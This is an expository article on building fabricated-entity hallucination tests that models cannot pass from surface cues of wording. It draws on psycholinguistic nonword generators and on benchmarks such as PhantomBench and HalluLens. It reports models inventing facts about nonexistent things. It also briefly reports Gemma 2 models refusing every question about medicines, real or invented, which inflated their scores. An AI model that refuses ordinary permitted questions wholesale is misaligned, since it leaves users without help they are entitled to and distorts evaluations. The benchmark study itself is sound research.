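# Building fabricated-entity hallucination tests that models cannot solve from surface cues

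## What a fabricated-entity test measures

Language models often state false things fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. A fabricated-entity test is one way to measure this. The tester makes up a name or term that refers to nothing (the fabricated entity), asks a model about it, and records whether the model makes claims about it or declines to. The name may resemble that of a person, place, event, drug or piece of software.

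In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) asked several models where the "Delta Air train crash" took place. The exact phrase appears nowhere in the 3.4 billion documents they searched. Gemma 3 12B fabricated an answer, placing the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and giving it a second name, the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B hedged that this "is not a widely known aviation incident", but then fabricated a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on 1 November 2017. Qwen 3 8B abstained, answering that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name.

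An abstention is an answer that declines to supply facts about the item or says that it may not exist. The hallucination rate is the share of questions about fabricated entities that a model answers without abstaining, so a model that abstains on 70 of 100 questions has a rate of 30%. An abstention can still contain errors. After abstaining on one question, Qwen went on to describe a Delta plane grounded in 2017 by a train derailment near Atlanta's airport. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions from various models and found that 23 made specific claims about related matters and that 11 of those 23 included something false or invented.

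Fabricated-entity tests are attractive because they need no answer key. Any specific fact about a thing that does not exist is invented, so the tester only has to check whether the model offered one. Marking ordinary factual questions requires comparing responses with the right answers, which is laborious and unreliable. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic checker to compare the individual claims in long answers with Wikipedia, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76.8% of the time. For questions about nonexistent things, the automatic judge only had to decide whether the model had treated the thing as real, and it agreed with people 94.8% of the time. New items also take little effort to make, which helps when old test questions keep leaking into training data.

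Fabricated-entity tests have the same advantage in programming. When a task has a solution, bad code may be a fabrication or an ordinary bug. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) points out that if the request names a software package that nobody has published, every line that uses the package is ungrounded. These fabrications are also dangerous, because an attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install the package.

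Testers cannot be sure that a name they call "nonexistent" is absent from a model's training data, because they cannot search everything the model has read. It is safer to describe such names as designed to be unfamiliar, as *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) does with its invented cities, countries, drugs and diseases, than as proven absent from the training data.

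### Form and knowledge

Qwen may have abstained on the train crash because it had nothing stored about such an event. It may also have abstained because the phrase looked wrong. Airlines do not run railways, so someone with no knowledge of the news could reject the crash on that ground alone. The answer and the score are the same in either case.

Testers want to measure whether a model can tell what it knows from what it does not. Each item has a label, real or fabricated. Each also has surface cues, meaning properties of the wording, such as length, spelling or an odd pairing of words, that predict the label without any knowledge of the thing named. Where such cues exist, a rule that reads only the cues will beat chance. (The complete string always settles the label, since the string is what picks out the entity. The trouble comes from properties that carry over from one item to the next.)

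Suppose that 60 of 100 invented names look odd and none of 100 real names do. A model that rejects odd-looking names and answers everything else would have a hallucination rate of 40% and never reject a real name, so it would appear to have fair judgement. The same model would have a hallucination rate of 100% on a set of 100 invented names that all look ordinary. Psycholinguists face the same difficulty in the lexical decision task, where people decide whether a letter string is a word.

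Language models have easy access to cues of this kind. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "France" is typically a single token, while Gemma 2 reads the invented country "Norlandia" as a string of pieces beginning with "Nor". A model also assigns a probability to any string, and surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability:

surprisal(s) = −log₂ P(s)

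Surprisal measures how unlikely a model finds a word. A word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. High surprisal marks a name as unusual, regardless of whether the model has any information about whether the thing it names exists. Jung and Gonen found that all seven models they compared fabricated more about invented concepts with lower surprisal, though the correlation was weak, at about 0.2.

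They also found that models' abstention rates on invented concepts correlate much more strongly with their rates on rare real concepts (0.78) than with their rates on common ones (0.31). They conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which is useful because models hallucinate most on rare subjects. But the correlation does not show why the rates are related. Rare and invented names are both unusual strings, so a model that reacted only to unusual strings would produce the same pattern.

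### What surface cues do to the scores

Surface cues can make a model look more careful than it is. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) sorted their invented items by how fake they looked. Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, refused 40% of 30 questions with obviously invented names ("What is the capital of Karvistan?") and 13% of 30 with plausible ones ("Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"). A tester who used only the first list would measure a refusal rate three times as high as one who used only the second. The comparison is imperfect because the lists also differ in subject, and "Valmora" arguably sounds invented too.

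The gap is wider in software. Dasu and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models fabricated on 14% of prompts when the request contained a misspelled version of a real package name, but on 94% when it contained a well-formed name that nobody had published on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Some of that difference reflects real knowledge, since a model has to know the correct name to correct a misspelling. But the 94% is the rate when the spelling offers no clue that the package is fake. For the invented package dotenv-vault-lite, DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, produced an install command, a set of configuration options and a security tip. In all, 16 of the 17 models fabricated in response to that request.

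Across the whole benchmark, the choice of prompt explained 34% of the variance in outcomes and the choice of model 15%. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the list of items at least as much as on the model. Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 66% of the names they made by recombining real names of species and medicines, but 19% of the businesses, events and products that language models (including GPT-4o) had invented. The two lists differed in both subject and method of invention, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of form.

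A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer. The Gemma 2 models accepted 0% of the invented medicines in the same benchmark because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented. If the test had contained no real medicines, these refusals would have looked like a perfect ability to spot invented ones.

Cues also inflate the measured performance of detectors, which score whether an entity is real or known to a model. Many detectors use internal activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Gemma 2-2B computes 2,304 of them per token at each of its 26 layers. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. For example, a probe trained on the activations for 50 invented and 50 real names learns a weight for each number, then uses the weighted sum to score the next name. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell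 with bringing probes to this field. Their classifiers separated true from false statements more accurately than the model's output probabilities did.

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random invented item above a random real one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two invented names score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

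Galeone and colleagues report a probe that separates real from invented entities with an AUROC of 1.000 from the fifth layer of Gemma 2-2B onwards, but they describe all the invented entities in that set as "clearly non-existent by name". They also tried classifying entities using only the magnitude of the entity token's embedding, the fixed list of numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. This gave 83% accuracy. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so it can carry information about the token but not about whether the full name refers to anything. Most of the information a later-layer probe needs to separate the two groups is therefore available before the first layer.

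They anticipate this objection and report that one component of the model also separated well-known real entities from obscure real ones, with an AUROC of 0.993, on questions they describe as matched in surface form. They take this as evidence that the signal tracks how much the model has learned about an entity. The result is evidence against the idea that the detector merely spots nonsense. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the detector responds to rare word pieces, because obscure names tend to consist of rarer pieces than famous ones, even when the questions around them match closely.

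Surface cues alone can produce high scores on broader hallucination benchmarks, which contrast right and wrong answers instead of real and invented names. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) computed a score using only the overlap in wording between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, without access to any model. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used collection. Across the four of their six collections that put the answer text into the prompt, this text-only score accounted for 81% of the variation in AUROC among detection methods. In the other two, where models wrote their answers freely, the text-only score fell to chance and most detectors' scores also dropped, though two supervised probes still reached about 0.91 on one of these collections. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found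 that probes trained on one dataset performed close to chance on another, as one would expect if they had learned patterns specific to the first dataset.

### The chemist's objection

A fair objection is that recognising an ill-formed name is itself a kind of knowledge. A chemist can reject "pentamethylmethane" without looking it up, because methane has only four hydrogen atoms to replace and so cannot carry five methyl groups. If the chemist deserves credit for that, it seems odd to deny credit to a model that rejects a badly formed drug name.

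The model deserves credit only for knowing how names in the field work. The name "2,3,7-trimethylnonane" follows the chemist's rule, but you would have to check the chemical record to learn whether anyone has ever made the compound.

Dasu and colleagues have evidence that models, too, can have one kind of knowledge without the other. On requests for things that are impossible in principle, such as an algorithm that would break a proven limit, hallucination fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest. On requests involving plausible packages and features that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. Two models from one family, gpt-oss at 20 and at 120 billion parameters, fabricated at nearly the same rate on the plausible items, 79% and 80%. MiniMax-M3 was an exception at 31%, so a much lower rate is possible.

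A model that relies on naming patterns should also make the opposite error, rejecting real names that look strange. Most readers could not tell from the names alone that *Nesomys narindaensis* is an extinct rodent from Madagascar, while *Penapis lusitanica* was invented by Bang and colleagues. There is little direct evidence of models wrongly rejecting real names. Galeone and colleagues tested Gemma 2-2B on ten real entities with invented-sounding names, such as Vanuatu. It answered six of the ten questions correctly, compared with all 45 questions about other real entities. It refused none of the ten, so the four failures were apparently wrong answers rather than rejections.

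A comparison of two mountains suggests what knowledge of an entity might look like, apart from the form of its name. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) had Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, complete sentences about the heights of mountains. It gave the real Mount Cook 3,724 metres and the invented Mount Silverhorn about 2,800. The spread of its predictions at that point, a common measure of uncertainty, was almost the same for both, so its apparent confidence did not show which mountain was real. Its intermediate layers did differ. A readout of these layers produced words such as "climbers" and "Peaks" for Mount Cook, but only round numbers for Mount Silverhorn. This is a single example, and a word missing from the readout may still be present too faintly to register. Still, the difference concerns what the model has stored about the mountain, which the look of the name cannot supply.

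Testers have to state which ability a fabricated-entity test measures. If the invented names look invented, the test measures a grasp of naming patterns, and its results do little to predict how a model will treat a plausible invented name such as dotenv-vault-lite. To claim that a model or detector can tell what exists, testers have to show that the wording alone does not predict whether an entity is labeled real or fabricated.

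## How psycholinguists match invented words to real ones

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, have needed convincing invented words for decades, mainly for the lexical decision task. In this task, people press one of two keys to judge whether a letter string is a word, and a computer records how long they take. *The English Lexicon Project* (Balota, Yap and colleagues, 2007) collected these decisions on 40,481 English words and the same number of invented strings. Each of the 816 participants judged about 3,400 items. The average response took 788 milliseconds, and about 14% of responses were wrong.

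Researchers who run the task usually care about the real words. They may want to know whether people recognise common words faster than rare ones, or whether a word's sound matters in silent reading. They include invented strings to make participants consult their memory for words, but this fails if participants can reject the strings on sight. *UniPseudo* (New, Bourgin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of strings made only of consonants, such as "DZGLS". Participants soon notice that they can answer by looking for a vowel, and their response times then reveal little about reading.

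A nonword is any string that is not a word. A pseudoword is a nonword that follows the spelling and sound patterns of a language, so it could have been a word. "Flirp" is an English pseudoword. "Flpri" breaks the patterns of English, so it is a nonword but not a pseudoword.

### What mismatched nonwords did to experiments

In a 1998 study by Gibbs and Van Orden, participants took an average of 496 milliseconds to recognise real words when the nonwords around them broke the rules of English spelling, and 558 milliseconds when the nonwords were legal pseudowords. The average rose to 698 milliseconds when the nonwords were pseudohomophones, which sound like real words (as "brane" does). Although the question stayed the same, responses to real words were 41% slower with pseudohomophones than with nonwords that broke the spelling rules.

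This is probably because people do only as much work as the list requires. If the nonwords are illegal strings, a glance at the spelling is enough. With legal pseudowords, readers have to check whether they know the word, and with pseudohomophones they have to check the exact spelling, because the string sounds like a real word. Correct answers alone don't show which strategy a reader used.

The choice of nonwords can also change which findings appear. Psychologists long disagreed about whether people recognise a word faster or slower when many other words resemble it. Balota and colleagues cite a review by Andrews that attributed much of the disagreement to some experimenters using legal nonwords and others using illegal ones. They add that the make-up of a list can reverse an effect as well as change its size.

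Even small, accidental mismatches between words and nonwords can affect results. In one experiment in *A word's meaning affects the decision in lexical decision* (Chumbley and Balota, 1984), the nonwords happened to be one letter shorter than the words. Participants responded faster than they otherwise would have, and the effects the study was meant to measure shrank. Nobody had told the participants about the difference, and they may not have been aware of using it.

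In *Masked phonological priming effects in English*, Rastle and Brysbaert (2006) studied an effect so small that any such cue could matter. In masked priming, the experimenter flashes one string (the prime) too briefly for the participant to notice it and then shows the target. Rastle and Brysbaert tested whether a prime that sounds like the target speeds up the decision. It did, by 13 milliseconds at first and by 9 after they removed a confound from the materials. The drop is nearly a third of the original effect, though some of it may be chance variation between experiments. The remaining effect was still statistically significant.

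Careful selection by hand does not solve the problem, because experimenters have intuitions about which items are easier to recognise. Balota and colleagues describe work by Forster, who showed word-recognition researchers pairs of well-matched items and asked which one people would recognise faster. The researchers predicted the answer very well. They evidently knew something about the items that the matching did not control for, and an experimenter with that knowledge can unintentionally pick items that favour a hypothesis. This is one reason psycholinguists moved towards programs that generate nonwords by stated rules.

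### Which properties to match

The simplest property to match is length, in letters and in syllables. Researchers also match the frequency of letter sequences, such as bigrams (two letters) and trigrams (three letters). For example, "milk" contains the bigrams "mi", "il" and "lk" and the trigrams "mil" and "ilk". Researchers count either how many different words contain a sequence (type frequency) or how often the sequence appears in running text, where common words count for more (token frequency). They then compare the figures for real and invented words.

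Averaging bigram frequency over a whole string can hide a sequence that English doesn't use. New and colleagues note that no English word contains "qr", so one "qr" gives a string away however common its other bigrams are. The sequence "ing" is common at the end of an English word but rare at the start, so a careful match also compares sequences position by position.

Psycholinguists also measure how closely an invented word resembles whole words. A word's orthographic neighbours are the words made by changing one of its letters, so the neighbours of "milk" include "silk", "mild", "mill" and "mink". Short words tend to have many neighbours. Long words tend to have few or none, so researchers often use edit distance for them instead, which is the smallest number of letters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. A common measure is the average edit distance to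 the 20 nearest words.

Syllable structure covers how many consonants come before and after each vowel. "Milk" and "trip" both have four letters and one syllable, but "milk" has two consonants after the vowel and "trip" has two before it. Grammar also affects spelling. If half of the real words are plurals in "-s" and none of the invented ones are, the last letter becomes a cue to which words are real.

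Hamed and Zesch, in *Generating Nonwords for Vocabulary Proficiency Testing*, compared how well several of these measures capture whether a string looks like English. They mixed 21 nonwords from LexTALE, an established vocabulary test whose invented words are known to fool people, with 10,000 random letter strings, and ranked the whole collection by each measure. A good measure would put the 21 nonwords near the top. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. For each LexTALE nonword, they calculated the fraction of items ranked at or above it that were LexTALE nonwords, and then averaged the 21 fractions.

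Counting neighbours scored only 0.02, bigram frequency 0.13 and trigram frequency 0.30. Taking account of whether a sequence came at the start, middle or end of the string raised the scores to 0.43 for bigrams and 0.67 for trigrams. Counting neighbours did badly mainly on short strings, where even random letters are often one step from a word. On eight-letter strings it scored 0.57, still below the 0.81 for positional trigrams.

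However, pseudowords are easy to distinguish from random letters. The best measure ranked "dand" and "whil" highly, but also "sherotspia", which few English speakers would take for a word. A measure that separates pseudowords from random letters may still be too coarse to match pseudowords with real words.

### Substituting letters, applying rules and filtering

The oldest way to make a pseudoword is to change a letter or two in a real word. Balota and colleagues made all 40,481 of their nonwords this way, alternating between early, middle and late positions so that participants could not learn where to look. A pseudoword made this way keeps the real word's length and most of its letter sequences.

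The weakness of changing one letter in a real word is that readers can still recognize the original. New and colleagues give the example of "addomen", in which most readers will see "abdomen". The problem is worse for longer words, because more of the original letters remain. Words in the English Lexicon Project average eight letters, and changing one letter in a word of that length leaves seven in place. New and colleagues cite two studies that found that response times to a pseudoword depend on how common the original word is. A participant who rejects "addomen" may be spotting a misspelling of a word they know rather than finding that the string matches nothing in memory.

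The ARC Nonword Database avoids this by building strings from rules. *358,534 Nonwords*, by Rastle, Harrington and Coltheart, describes a model of which sounds and spellings can occur together in the one-syllable words of Australian and southern British English. The model generates possible pronunciations and then spells them, which produces 358,534 nonwords, of which 48,534 are pseudohomophones. The pseudohomophones are labelled, so a researcher can request or exclude them, and the results of Gibbs and Van Orden suggest that this choice matters a great deal. The rules cover only one-syllable English words, and extending them to longer words would require rules for how English syllables combine.

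WordGen, a program from 2004, needs no such rules. It puts letters together at random, then checks that the string is not a word and has the properties the researcher asked for, such as a certain number of neighbours or a certain bigram frequency. If the string fails any check, the program discards it and tries again. There are about 209 billion strings of eight letters, and hardly any of them look like English, so a strict request can take a long time. Researchers also have to translate "looks like my words" into numbers, which New and colleagues say is hard for anyone who does not regularly work with letter statistics. If they leave out a property that matters, the program will not control for it.

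### How Wuggy builds a match

Wuggy, a program that appeared in 2010, starts from the real word that needs a match. If a researcher enters "milk", the program goes through five steps to look for pseudowords built in the same way.

Wuggy first divides words into segments. Its vocabulary list for each language marks the syllable boundaries, and Wuggy splits every syllable into an onset (the consonants before the vowel), a nucleus (the vowel or vowels) and a coda (the consonants after). "Milk" becomes m + i + lk. A segment can be empty, like the onset of "ilk".

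Then it builds a chain, a record of which segments follow which, in which position, and how often. Suppose English had only five words: milk, silk, mist, risk and girl. Four onsets (m, s, r and g) lead to the nucleus "i", and "i" leads to four codas ("lk" in two words, and "st", "sk" and "rl" in one each). Following every possible path gives 4 × 4 = 16 strings, of which five are the original words and 11 are new combinations such as "misk", "mirl" and "gilk". One of the 11 is "gist", a real English word, so the program also has to check its output against a full dictionary. Unlike WordGen, it spends no time on strings like "lkmi", because no path through the chain leads to them.

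The chain for a whole language allows an enormous number of strings, so Wuggy next restricts it by segment length. "Milk" has segments of one, one and two letters, so the program keeps only paths with that pattern. This fixes both the total length and the syllable structure.

The fourth step matches frequency. For each link in "milk", Wuggy looks up how many words contain it and searches for strings whose links have nearly the same counts. If it finds none, it widens the permitted difference in powers of two (4, 8, 16 and so on) and searches again. The closest matches come out first, and unlike a WordGen user, the researcher does not have to guess a suitable tolerance in advance.

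Finally, Wuggy controls how much of the original word it keeps. By default it changes one segment in every three, so a one-syllable word gets one new segment and a two-syllable word gets two. Two changes make the source much harder to recognise than it is in "addomen".

For "milk", the program generates "misk" and "mirl". Both keep the "mi" and replace the coda with another of the same length and similar frequency.

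Someone changing one letter of "milk" by hand could just as easily have arrived at "pilk", "malk" or "milp". Wuggy treats "pilk" and "malk" as too wordlike to be good partners for "milk". The ending of "malk", for example, occurs in "talk", "walk", "chalk" and "stalk", whereas few common words besides "milk" and "silk" end in "-ilk". An invented word that is more typical of English than its partner is as much of a cue as one that is less typical, because a participant or a classifier could learn to label the more ordinary-looking string in each pair as the fake.

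Wuggy never generates "milp". English has "help", "gulp" and "scalp", but no familiar word in which "lp" follows "i", so the chain has no link from "i" to "lp". Most English speakers would probably accept "milp" as a possible word, but Wuggy can only recombine existing links, so it excludes some harmless strings along with the bad ones.

### Chains of letters

Wuggy needs a vocabulary divided into syllables, which someone has to prepare for each language. Later generators work directly with letters. UniPseudo, which New and colleagues built, takes a list of real words of equal length, preferably at least 100. It records the trigrams (three-letter sequences) at each position in those words, then builds an invented word by chaining trigrams so that each begins with the last two letters of the one before. The program is more likely to choose trigrams that occur more often at that position in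 the listed words.

In their French example, "tensus", the program took "ten" from the start of *tennis*, "ens" starting at the second letter of *pensée*, "nsu" starting at the third letter of *consul* and "sus" from the end of *dessus*. Every three-letter sequence in "tensus" therefore occurs at the same position in a real word, but no source word supplies more than half of the letters.

Because the researcher supplies UniPseudo's input words, the pseudowords share whatever those words have in common. English past-tense verbs yield strings like "beaped" and "wasked", and French present participles, which end in "-ant", yield only pseudowords ending in "-ant". Wuggy draws on the whole French vocabulary, so it will produce other endings, and these create a cue that separates the pseudowords from real participles.

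The same freedom makes errors possible. The English "pseudoverbs" that New and colleagues give as examples include "yelped" and "railed", which are ordinary words. A generator can only recognise words on its list, so a real word missing from the list can be labelled as invented. New and colleagues advise generating about three times as many strings as needed and choosing the best by eye. That would catch "yelped", but it would also bring back the experimenter's intuitions.

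The comparison used 2,400 eight-letter French words, and each generator produced 2,400 pseudowords. One generator, CGCA, also chains letter sequences but distinguishes only the beginning, middle and end of a word. The trigram figures below are averages for the full lists. The other two columns come from the first 100 items of each list, which two researchers coded by hand.

| | Trigram frequency (by type) | One letter away from a real word | Real root plus a prefix or suffix |
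|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 974 | 70% | not coded |
| UniPseudo | 943 | 32% | 19% |
| CGCA | 832 | 13% | 11% |
| Wuggy | 789 | 6% | 7% |

UniPseudo's trigram frequencies did not differ significantly from those of the real words, while those of CGCA and Wuggy were clearly lower. A classifier that judged each string only by its similarity to earlier ones was also least able to tell UniPseudo's strings from real words. The comparison favours UniPseudo somewhat, because it took its trigrams from the words it had to match and Wuggy did not. New and colleagues also accepted the first string Wuggy offered for each word, where a researcher would normally choose among several. In English, the gap between UniPseudo and Wuggy was smaller. For uninflected English words, the bigrams and trigrams in UniPseudo's strings were significantly more frequent than those in the real words, which is the same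 fault that disqualifies "malk".

The column for near neighbours shows a problem with all three programs. A rule that calls a string a word if it is one letter away from some other word would classify 82% of items in these samples correctly when the pseudowords came from Wuggy and 69% when they came from UniPseudo, although UniPseudo's trigrams matched almost perfectly. Matching on one property does not ensure a match on the others. A generator cannot solve this simply by increasing the number of neighbours, because a pseudoword one letter away from a real word may look like a misspelling of it.

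The length of the letter sequences involves a similar compromise. Longer sequences capture more of the language's patterns but also contain larger pieces of real words. For words of three to five letters, New and colleagues recommend bigrams, because trigrams give results too similar to existing words. In *Around the world in 60 words*, van Rijn, Sun and colleagues (2023) used longer sequences, of five letters. They wanted a vocabulary test that a computer could produce in many languages from Wikipedia alone, and linguists had found that sequences of five sounds capture most of a language's sound patterns.

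Their program first adds four asterisks to both ends of every word, so that the beginning and end count as context. The first five-character sequences in "carrion" are then "\*\*\*\*c", "\*\*\*ca" and "\*\*car". To make a pseudoword, the program draws a sequence that starts with four asterisks, then one that overlaps it by four characters, and continues until it draws a sequence that ends in an asterisk. Each new letter depends on the previous four characters. The program discards real words, strings of unusual length and likely compounds. Discarding compounds matters in German, where joining words produces new strings that still mean something.

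Van Rijn and colleagues then paired the pseudowords with real words. Each five-letter sequence has a probability given what precedes it, and their program compared the logarithms of these probabilities position by position. Suppose a short word has the values −1, −3 and −2. A pseudoword with −1, −2 and −2 differs from it by an average of 0.33. Another with −3, −1 and −2 has the same total as the word, −6, and so the same overall probability, but it differs by an average of 1.33 because its rare and common parts are in different places. The program would choose the first pseudoword. It matched 1,000 pseudowords to real words this way, then kept the 500 that looked least like misspellings of real words.

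The invented words match real ones well by the method's own measure, but they vary in quality. The published English example pairs the real word "carrion" with the invented word "washioneer". A reader who knows neither word might still suspect "washioneer" because it appears to combine "wash" with the ending of "engineer". Those parts make no sense together, which letter statistics do not detect.

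British participants got 86% of the English items right, and Dutch, French and Italian participants, for whom English was a foreign language, got 84%. Van Rijn and colleagues suggest that most of their participants knew English well, but obviously invented words would also raise weaker speakers' scores. The gap between native and non-native speakers was much larger in the other languages. On the Italian items, for example, Italians scored 92% and Germans 61%.

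They also gave the test to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It scored 98% in English, and it scored higher than native speakers in French and Spanish but lower in German and Dutch. Since the words and pseudowords had similar five-letter statistics, GPT-3 must have used something else to tell them apart. We can't tell from the scores whether it had memorized the real words or detected that the parts of strings like "washioneer" don't fit together.

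### Yes/no vocabulary tests

In the lexical decision task, nonwords are mostly a way to make people read properly, but in vocabulary tests they are used to detect false claims of knowledge. The quickest way to find out how many words people know is to show them a list and ask, but some will claim to know words they don't, out of optimism or a wish to do well. If the list contains only real words, the tester can't detect these claims without asking for definitions. If it also includes a nonword such as "interfate", the tester knows that anyone who claims to know it is wrong.

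This makes the yes/no vocabulary test the closest human counterpart to a fabricated-entity test. Meara and Jones published an early version in 1987 with 150 items, two thirds of them real words. Lemhöfer and Broersma designed LexTALE for experiments with advanced learners of English. It takes about five minutes and has 40 real words and 20 nonwords. The real words are uncommon, occurring between about 1 and 20 times per million words of text. The nonwords include "destription", "mensible", "proom" and "rebondicate".

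Several of these nonwords are real words with a letter changed, so they share the drawback of "addomen". A learner who accepts "destription" may be claiming to know a word they have never seen, or may have misread it as "description". The misspelled software package names in Dasu and colleagues' benchmark are ambiguous in the same way, since a model that answers a question about one may be answering about the real package. "Proom" and "rebondicate" have no obvious original, so a "yes" to them is easier to interpret.

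LexTALE averages the accuracy on words and the accuracy on nonwords:

score = 100 × (accuracy on words + accuracy on nonwords) / 2

A person who says "yes" to everything gets all 40 words right and all 20 nonwords wrong. Simple counting would give that person 67%, but the formula gives 50%, the same as for someone who says "no" to everything. Van Rijn and colleagues point out that the uneven numbers are still a weakness, because participants can exploit "yes" being the right answer twice as often as "no". They also object to the fixed order of the items, which people who take part in many online studies can memorise, and to the lack of a time limit, which lets participants look words up.

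Hamed and Zesch compared LexTALE with a test that used computer-generated nonwords. They chose the nonwords using their positional trigram ranking and the real words in the same way as LexTALE's. Forty-five students at two German universities took both tests. They recognised about the same share of real words on each, 70% on LexTALE and 73% on the new test, but correctly rejected 75% of LexTALE's nonwords and 90% of the computer-generated ones.

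The difference hardly mattered for measuring vocabulary. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.68, and at 0.70 when Hamed and Zesch counted only the real words. They concluded that nonwords serve only as distractors, which make students cautious enough to reveal which real words they do not know, and that testers can leave nonwords out of the score.

That workaround isn't available for a fabricated-entity test, because its main result is the share of invented items that a model accepts. By that measure, the students' rate of false claims in one study would have fallen from 25% to 10% between two tests, although their knowledge had not changed.

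## How current benchmarks invent their entities

Generators such as Wuggy make single words, but most things people ask language models about have names of several words, such as "Geneva International Music Competition". A tester who invents such a name has to decide how much of it to make up. The words can all be invented, or they can all be real and only their combination new.

Benchmarks for language models use four main methods to invent items. Recombining parts of real names keeps the vocabulary of a field but can join words that don't belong together. Asking a language model to make up names fixes only the instructions it is given, so the names reflect that model's naming patterns. Filling a template from a list of invented parts keeps the template's wording constant, so anything odd is in the inserted parts. Altering a real item leaves most of it intact, so a reader may recognise the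 original, as with "addomen".

### Recombining parts of real names

Jung and Gonen used recombination to make all 62,411 items in PhantomBench, including the "Delta Air train crash". They started from 17 sources of real names. Five list medical, scientific and legal terms, which name general ideas such as "nuclear chemistry". The other twelve list entities, which are particular things, and most of these are events such as festivals, elections and accidents.

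Their program first makes new words by joining the front of one real word to the back of another. It cuts each word at a common prefix or suffix so that the pieces look like ordinary word parts. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule". The program then takes a real term and replaces either the first or the second half of its words. Replacing "nuclear" with the new word turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The pool of replacements also includes real words, so some of the terms contain no invented word. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines the name of a drug with the name of a skin complaint.

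To invent entities, the program counts the two- and three-word sequences in the real names of each category. It uses the frequent sequences as patterns, such as "Methods in" for conferences and "Battle for" for historical events. It then completes each pattern with rarer words or phrases, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

The entities therefore combine words typical of their category in a familiar frame, but the program does not check whether the pieces make sense together. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" could easily be real. "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital" and "Hama Battle of Fort" look wrongly assembled. "Polish Amarante municipal election" reads smoothly, but Amarante is a town in Portugal. These names have the same weakness as "washioneer", except that the mismatched pieces are whole words. Human raters also judged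 the invented entities less specific than rare real ones.

Recombination also produces names of real things surprisingly often. Jung and Gonen found 28% of their 109,573 candidates in the corpus they searched, and discarded them. They then limited each pattern to 20 entities, since a detector could learn to recognise a pattern that appeared in hundreds of invented names. They did not limit how many entities came from each source, and a single collection of medical terms, MeDAL, supplied 45% of the final items.

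Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, six of them on the full benchmark. They weighted each source equally when averaging, so MeDAL does not dominate the results. The hallucination rates for those six were 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 10.3% for Qwen 3 8B, 16.5% for Gemma 2 9B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. General caution explains part of this spread, because Llama 3.1 and the two Qwen models also abstained relatively often on well-known real concepts.

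Four of Google's proprietary Gemini models answered questions about a smaller selection of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities. Averaged over both groups and all four basic types of question, their rates were:

| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% |

Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model than Gemini 3.6 Flash, fabricated 8% of the time on the same items. The Gemini models fabricated 3% to 14% of the time when asked only whether something existed, but 33% to 42% of the time when asked what a term meant.

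Larger models were not reliably better. On the entities, the fabrication rate rose from 10% for Qwen 3 14B (14 billion parameters) to 27% for Qwen 3 32B, and from 5% for Llama 3.1 8B to 21% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90% for the original. But SaulLM, a legal model based on Mistral 7B, fabricated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for Mistral.

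The results for individual sources suggest that the form of the name matters too. One medical source, UMNSRS, yielded blended words such as "Airsicol" and "Clutterine", while another, NCBI-disease, yielded combinations such as "hemophilia lymphoma". When asked what the names meant, all six core models fabricated less often for the UMNSRS items, at an average of 22% against 47%. The unfamiliar spellings may have made the models more cautious, or "hemophilia lymphoma" may be easier to explain because both of its parts mean something. The sources also differ in subject, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

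Bang and colleagues used a simpler kind of recombination in the MixedEntities part of HalluLens. They swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked that the results were not in the databases the real names came from. They made 2,000 names in each of the four domains.

Acceptance rates varied widely by domain. GPT-4o treated 22% of the invented medicines as real, 68% of the animals, 82% of the plants and 91% of the bacteria. Species names suit this method because they have two parts and biologists reuse the second part freely. For example, "lusitanica" means "of Portugal" and occurs in the names of many unrelated species, so a name like *Penapis lusitanica* doesn't look assembled from parts. But developers may also have trained their models to be more careful about medicines, as the blanket refusals of the Gemma 2 models suggest.

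### Asking a language model to invent names

Bang and colleagues built the other part of the test, GeneratedEntities, by having language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products. Each request specified a type of thing and, for businesses and events, a city or country. The results included "Storyhouse", a bookstore in Hong Kong, and "JetPrintIMIO", a brand of printer. The researchers removed any name that a web search found, which left 1,950 names across three repetitions.

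Bang and colleagues used three models in rotation, with two proposing names and the third combining them, because acceptance rates depended on which model had generated the names. Mistral Nemo, for example, did best on names it had generated itself, though it still accepted 75% of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both did worse on names that Llama had generated. A benchmark with a single generator could therefore favour some models by accident.

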